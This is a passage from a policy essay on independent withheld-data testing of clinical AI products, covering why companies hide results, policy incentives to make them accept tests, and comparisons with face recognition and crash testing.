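Buyers also can't assume the worst about a silent company if it may never have been tested. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose that only half of the companies have been tested, that testing is unrelated to quality, and that publishing is free. Tested companies with sensitivities of 95%, 90% and 85% publish their results, and those with 80% and 75% don't. Most silent companies are untested, and the untested companies average 85%, so a sensible buyer will estimate a silent company's sensitivity at about 83%. The company with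 75% does better by hiding its result than by publishing it.

Staying silent is even safer for a company when tests are rare. If only one company in ten has had a test, the estimate for a silent company is about 84.7%, almost the same as if nobody were hiding anything. Clinical AI is close to this situation, since few products have been through a public comparison.

Private testing makes it even harder to tell why a company has published no independent results. AuntMinnieEurope's *Newton's Tree debuts AI evaluation service* describes a British company that offers AI developers performance testing through a network of hospitals in Europe and the United States, to help them reach the market faster. Such a service could produce useful independent evidence, but if developers can keep the results private, a hospital won't know whether a company without a published result failed a test or never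 took one.

The commentary on the English study proposes a way to stop companies from hiding results. Companies could take part only if they agreed beforehand to have their results published under their own names, and the organisers would publish a list of every company they had invited. This would prevent what happened in Moscow and let buyers see which companies had declined. However, a company that declines before the test has no result to hide. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that requiring sellers to publish any test they run can lead them not to test at all, because buyers then know that a silent seller may simply not have tested.

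Buyers could still ask why the company declined testing. A refusal would be informative if companies could predict their results accurately, because those expecting the best results would volunteer first and the others would look worse by comparison. But companies often can't do this, and their costs and potential losses also differ. A refusal therefore reflects both how good the company thinks its product is and how much it has to lose.

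### When buyers don't penalise silence

Unravelling also stops if buyers don't hold silence against a company. In the example of five products, suppose buyers kept assuming 85% for every silent company after the best ones had published. The companies with 80% and 75% would then have no reason to publish, even if publishing were free and everyone knew they had results.

People seem to be too trusting when others withhold information. In a laboratory experiment that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, some participants could reveal or withhold a number, and others had to guess it. The guessers did not lower their guesses enough when the number was withheld, so participants with low numbers benefited from withholding them.

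Hospitals have had few radiology AI products with published evidence to choose from. Van Leeuwen's team found in 2020 that two-thirds of 100 products on the European market had no scientific publication. By 2023, at least a third of Dutch radiology departments were using commercial AI in patient care. These figures don't show that the departments bought products without publications, but companies were clearly able to bring such products to market. Ward reports in *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* that the proportion of European products with peer-reviewed evidence has grown since then, although most of that evidence still doesn't address whether patients benefit.

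Some organisations reward openness. The American College of Radiology, for example, gives manufacturers a badge in its product directory if they volunteer extra information about an FDA-cleared product (ACR, 2024). Buyers can see which products lack the badge, which makes it easier to notice when a company hasn't volunteered this information. But a company can earn the badge without doing well on an independent test, so a missing badge is weak evidence about a product's accuracy.

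A hospital that wanted to penalise companies for not responding to a test invitation would have to decide how heavily. Companies often fail to respond even when no test is involved. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* reports that only ten of 16 companies completed a questionnaire confirming what their products could do. Suppose that half of all products are good, and that 60% of companies with good products decline a test, compared with 80% of those with weak ones. A refusal would then justify further questions, but if a hospital rejected every product whose maker had declined, about 43% of the rejected products would be good.

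## Policies that could make companies accept independent tests

A company's refusal to take an independent test is weak evidence about its product, so regulators and buyers gain more by getting companies to accept tests than by interpreting their refusals. They can increase the reward for a good result, reduce the damage from a bad one, lower the cost of the test, or penalize refusal.

The table shows how three policies would change the expected value of a test for the established company in the earlier example, which had an 80% chance of a good result. The last column is for a company with a weaker product, which has the same money at stake but only a 20% chance of a good result. All the figures are illustrative.

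| Policy | Gain | Loss | Cost | Expected value, 80% chance | Expected value, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1m | $5m | $0.1m | −$0.3m | −$3.9m |
| Free testing | $1m | $5m | $0 | −$0.2m | −$3.8m |
| Confidential first attempt | $1m | $1m | $0.1m | +$0.5m | −$0.7m |
| Credit in the regulator's review | $3m | $5m | $0.1m | +$1.3m | −$3.5m |

Free testing persuades neither company, because the cost of the test was not the main deterrent. Credit and confidentiality both persuade the stronger company, but they affect the weaker one very differently. An extra $1 million of gain is worth $800,000 to the stronger company and only $200,000 to the weaker one. Cutting the loss by $1 million is worth $200,000 to the stronger company and $800,000 to the weaker one. Rewards therefore attract companies that are confident in their products, while protection also appeals to companies that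 have doubts. This is an argument for protection, because regulators most need to find weak products.

### A legal requirement

If the law requires a test, a company has to weigh the risk of a bad result against losing the whole market. In the United States, the FDA could write a withheld test into the special controls for a type of class II device. In the EU, the European Commission can adopt "common specifications", which manufacturers have to follow unless they can justify an equivalent approach.

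EU law already requires independent testing for some medical products. Before a company can sell a class D diagnostic test, such as one that screens donated blood for HIV, its notified body must ask an EU reference laboratory to check the claimed performance. This requirement applies only if the EU has designated a laboratory for that kind of test, and the first of these laboratories began work in October 2024. No similar rule covers software that reads medical images.

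The cost per product depends on how many products share a test set. If a set costs $2 million to build, each product's share is $100,000 when 20 products use it and $1 million when only two do. The larger share is about what Obermeyer says the whole FDA process costs now. Requiring independent tests is therefore easier to justify for a crowded market, such as chest X-ray software, than for a product with one competitor.

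Companies could avoid a rule requiring independent tests by changing how they describe their products. For example, a company could describe software that finds lung nodules as software that only flags which scans a radiologist should read first. A company could also keep selling a version that the regulator authorised before the rule took effect. To prevent this, the regulator could define the rule by what the software detects and set a date by which older products must also be tested.

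The UK could consider such a rule as it rethinks how it regulates medical AI. On 10 September, MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) announced a national commission's recommendations. They include staged authorisation, in which new models start under close supervision, and stronger enforcement powers. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that these powers would include fines, and that 61% of respondents to the commission's earlier research thought current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient.

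A withheld test would fit well at the start of staged authorisation, before a product reaches its first patients. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* calls for national platforms to test algorithms independently. The commentary on the English eye study, co-written by the commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, recommends independent comparisons. The government has not yet responded to the commission.

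### Credit towards authorisation

A regulator could reward a good result on an independent test by letting it replace the company's own accuracy study, or by reviewing the product sooner. The FDA could accept the substitution case by case under its existing powers. Reviewing some products sooner would require more staff or make other applicants wait longer.

The company in the example doesn't need the full extra $2 million in the table. It breaks even when a good result is worth $1.375 million, so credit worth $375,000 would be enough. If Obermeyer's estimate of the cost of the FDA process is right, excusing a company from a substantial part of that process could provide most or all of the incentive.

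The FDA has already shown some willingness to accept other assurances in place of evidence before sale. Obermeyer describes a planned FDA pathway that relaxes the initial requirements for AI devices used in a Medicare programme for chronic disease. Giving companies credit for an independent test would be safer than this pathway, because the regulator would replace one accuracy test with another instead of postponing the evidence.

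Companies could exploit the credit by choosing the test holder with the easiest cases. The regulator would also lose the company's study, which might have matched the intended use better. The regulator could limit both problems by naming the test sets it accepts and the intended uses each one covers.

### Purchase and payment conditions

Even without regulatory power, health services and insurers can press companies to take an independent test by refusing to pay for products that have no independent result. The established company expects to lose $0.3 million by taking the test, so it should take it if declining would cost more than that in lost business. The weaker company would take it only if declining cost more than $3.9 million. A medium-sized buyer might therefore persuade the first company but not the second, and declining the test would then be better evidence of a weak product.

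In England, officials have begun to use the independent eye-screening results to decide which products to consider. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review, compares the eight products in the English study with human graders. Three of them (EyeArt, Eyecheckup AI and NEC) had comparable sensitivity for referable disease, including across age and ethnic groups, but lower specificity. The review rated the other five as less sensitive, including Remidio, even though it was the only product that had met both of the NHS's minimum standards for graders. The choice of pass mark therefore affected which companies' products remained under consideration.

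The review recommends trying suitable products in working clinics, but not yet adopting them nationally. It found no recent UK evidence on cost-effectiveness, and no study had tested the proposed combination of software and human graders. In *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the UK National Screening Committee invited comments until 3 August and said it did not currently recommend automated grading. Rudnicka (2025), in *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*, wrote that the study was not meant "to declare winners". But NEC Software Solutions already uses the result as advertising in *NEC Health's AI algorithm validated in landmark Lancet study*, although the larger reward, a national contract, is still uncertain.

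Tuberculosis screening has gone further. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended software for reading screening chest X-rays since 2021, initially based on three products. In 2024 it invited manufacturers to submit software for independent evaluation by FIND, a non-profit organisation in Geneva. A WHO advisory group considered the results in January 2025. Six products met the standard for people aged 15 and over, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a copy of the announcement published by the patient group EATG.

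FIND has a test set of almost 20,000 chest X-rays from five WHO regions, which it does not share with developers (FIND, 2024). Results on this set directly inform international policy. *Diagnostic accuracy of chest X-ray interpretation for tuberculosis* (2022) explains that FIND withholds the images because it wants to reuse them to test new products and versions for WHO.

WHO's approval guides countries and funders but doesn't oblige them to buy only approved products. WHO's draft specification for a separate scheme, *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*, sets minimum performance and warns that products that don't comply may be delisted, but it states that it is not designed for procurement. WHO's approval also doesn't settle whether the software benefits patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* describes WHO's recommendation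 as conditional and the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

Some binding payment rules require outside involvement. Germany's public health insurers pay for health apps on an official list. Under section 139e of Book V of the German Social Code, a company that can't yet prove its app's benefit may get a provisional listing, but must submit an evaluation plan written by an institution independent of the manufacturer. This rule is weaker than a withheld test because the company chooses the institution, which doesn't have to hold the data.

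Obermeyer proposes a stronger rule for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Medicare would create payment codes for types of AI instead of for individual companies' products, and would work with the FDA to set the accuracy a product needs to qualify. Obermeyer argues that Medicare's administrators could create the codes without new legislation, and that uncertainty about payment discourages investment. The codes would reward independent testing only if Medicare also required the accuracy figures to come from an outside body.

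The UK government could attach a similar condition to money it has already promised. It has pledged £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029, according to the trade news site Digital Health. Products like these differed widely in the Sheffield study, so the choice of product could matter a great deal.

These conditions would leave buyers with fewer products to choose from, and perhaps higher prices. Companies could avoid the conditions by selling to private hospitals, or by including the software free with a scanner or records system so that the hospital never buys it separately. A health service can prevent the second tactic by applying the conditions to the use of AI as well as its purchase.

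### A confidential first attempt

A test holder could offer a private trial run through its own entry rules, without any new law. The company would receive its result privately, then have six months to enter the public test or withdraw. If it entered, the test holder would publish its result from the public test. In the example, the company should take part if a bad result would cost it less than $3.5 million.

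A second attempt also makes a good product less likely to fail by chance. The good product in the earlier example failed about 30% of the time. If the company could try again on new cases and had to pass only once, that product would fail both attempts only about 9% of the time. For a product that falls just short of the standard, the chance of passing would rise only from about 2.5% to 5%.

The disadvantage of delaying publication is that failures stay hidden. Cleland and colleagues raise this objection to anonymous results, which they compare to a cancer trial that finds one drug works but doesn't reveal which. If the product is already on sale, the delay can harm patients. The product in the earlier example missed an extra 200 cancers a year, so it would miss about 100 extra cancers during six months of secrecy, although radiologists might catch some.

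The best policy is to send the first result to the regulator immediately but keep it from the public. A regulator that saw a dangerous result could restrict the product without waiting for the second test. Companies would have less protection, but a private report to a regulator is still less damaging than a public ranking. There is little reason to object to secrecy for products that are not yet on sale.

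Companies could also misuse the private run to tune their products, or withdraw whenever the result was bad. Limiting each product to one private attempt reduces the tuning. The test holder could publish how many companies withdrew, without naming them, so that readers would know, for instance, that the eight published results came from 12 entries. WHO's announcement gave the number of tuberculosis products that passed, but not the number that failed.

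### Subsidised tests

Free testing can still change a small company's decision to take part when less money is at stake. Suppose a start-up has to spend $150,000 to take part and has a 50% chance of a good result. It would gain $300,000 from a good result and lose $100,000 from a bad one. The expected value of taking part is −$50,000, or +$100,000 if somebody else pays the $150,000.

Compulsory tests would worsen what Amador calls a "competency trap" for smaller manufacturers if each company had to pay the full cost. A subsidy for small companies would address this if it covered the work of adapting the software as well as the test fee. The funder could base the subsidy on the size of the whole corporate group, to prevent large companies from claiming it through small subsidiaries.

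Governments already fund shared test data for tuberculosis. Germany's research ministry helped fund FIND's platform. The Stop TB Partnership holds 30,957 chest X-rays privately for independent tests and invites companies to apply for evaluation. Canadian government funding supports the projects and analyses.

Hospitals may need subsidies too. A hospital has to find, convert, anonymise and label its data before anyone can use them, while the developer may receive more of the benefit (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, *MedPerf*, 2021). A grant that covers only companies' fees would not increase the supply of test cases.

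### Publishing results and refusals

Publishing the names of companies that refuse works like a mild purchase condition. It costs almost nothing, and a test holder needs no special powers to do it. The established company in the example would take the test if being listed cost it more than $0.3 million in sales. Cleland and colleagues want organisers to publish which companies they invited and how each one responded. They also suggest that journals refuse anonymous studies, and that health services look for named results when they buy.

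Anonymity can also keep a company from benefiting from a good result. The UK National Screening Committee's review records only three products as matching human graders on both sensitivity and specificity, in each case for detecting any retinopathy. One of them is a disguised product from the Veterans Affairs study. It appears in the review only as "Masked ARIAS G" (ARIAS stands for automated retinal image analysis system), so no screening programme can use that result to choose it.

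Companies may ignore an invitation to take the test or reply that it doesn't fit their product. The test holder should publish each company's explanation next to the product's official intended use, so that buyers can judge whether the objection is reasonable. Naming companies publicly could also discourage them from entering at all. Naming will probably work best when a large buyer asks for the results.

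### Face recognition and crash tests

Independent testing has become standard in other industries, partly because buyers wanted the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Developers send their software to NIST, which tests it for free on photographs that NIST doesn't release and publishes the results with the developers' names. A 2019 report by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka on differences between demographic groups covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers.

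NIST's face recognition test closely resembles a withheld medical test. Both the software and the cases stay secret, and a good ranking helps a little-known company win customers. Governments also buy a lot of face recognition software, so developers have a strong reason to take part. But Amazon, which sold face recognition as a cloud service, did not take part in the 2019 study and said its service didn't suit NIST's test. Many companies that sell medical AI through the cloud could make the same argument.

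Washington State used its purchasing power to deal with that problem. Under a 2020 law, a public agency that uses face recognition must require the supplier to provide an interface that lets others independently test the software's accuracy. A health service could put the same condition in its contracts.

The comparison with NIST is weaker on cost. NIST usually knows from records whether two photographs show the same person, and it can use the same archive to test many products. A medical test holder may need several experts to label each case and needs different cases for each disease. National screening programmes come closest to NIST's position, because they own large collections of images with final grades and also buy the software.

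Carmakers can't keep a model out of independent crash tests by refusing to take part, because testers can buy the car from a dealer. Euro NCAP, a safety programme backed by governments and motoring organisations, published its first results in 1997. Carmakers complained that the standards were too strict for any car to earn four stars for occupant protection, but a Volvo did so within months.

A hospital that already uses a product may be able to test it, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model, but the software licence may restrict testing or publication. Governments could ban licence terms that prevent hospitals from evaluating a product and publishing the results. US rules already limit gag clauses for certified health record software, but they don't cover most imaging AI. A ban would cost very little, and it is the only policy here that doesn't depend on the company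 agreeing to take part.

### Side effects of successful schemes

If buyers rely on a list of approved products, companies already on it gain an advantage over newcomers. Trump administration health officials raised a similar concern about the Coalition for Health AI. Cleland and colleagues recommend repeating comparisons so that new products are not at a disadvantage.

WHO's earlier guidelines on tuberculosis software included three products, CAD4TB, INSIGHT CXR and qXR, according to *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*. Newer products had to wait until 2025 for WHO to complete another evaluation. *Bridging the analog divide* reports that WHO then endorsed one of them, Genki. A test holder could shorten the wait by running a test every six or 12 months and approving any product that meets a published standard.

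Regular tests can't remove every advantage an established supplier has. NEC also supplies OptoMize, the system that manages most English eye-screening programmes. A competitor could match NEC's accuracy and still find it harder to connect its software to OptoMize. Buyers would need to require open connections as well as independent test results.

Another concern is that companies will design products for the test instead of for patients. The MHRA has warned that developers could overfit to a national dataset. A similar problem arose in car crash testing, without any cheating. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn a good rating, and the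 institute began rating passenger-side protection the following year.

A medical AI company could concentrate on the diseases and scanners in a withheld test and neglect the rest of its product's intended use. New cases alone won't prevent this if they cover the same diseases and scanners. The test holder should occasionally add a relevant patient group or type of equipment without announcing it in advance, and report those results separately.

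A test holder could face lawsuits from companies and patients. Bose, an audio company, sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a critical review of its loudspeakers. The publisher won in the US Supreme Court in 1984 because Bose had not proved that the publisher knew the disputed statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Women with faulty PIP breast implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system, and a French appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

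Karargyris and colleagues warn that hospitals supplying test cases could be liable if somebody stole or misused shared patient data, which is one reason the researchers favour running the software inside each hospital. But running it there doesn't protect the test holder from legal claims about its results. The test holder can reduce that risk by letting companies challenge errors before publication, and by reporting measured accuracy on defined cases without declaring a product safe. A government that made the test compulsory should also insure the test holder or limit its liability for honest mistakes, while leaving it responsible for negligence.
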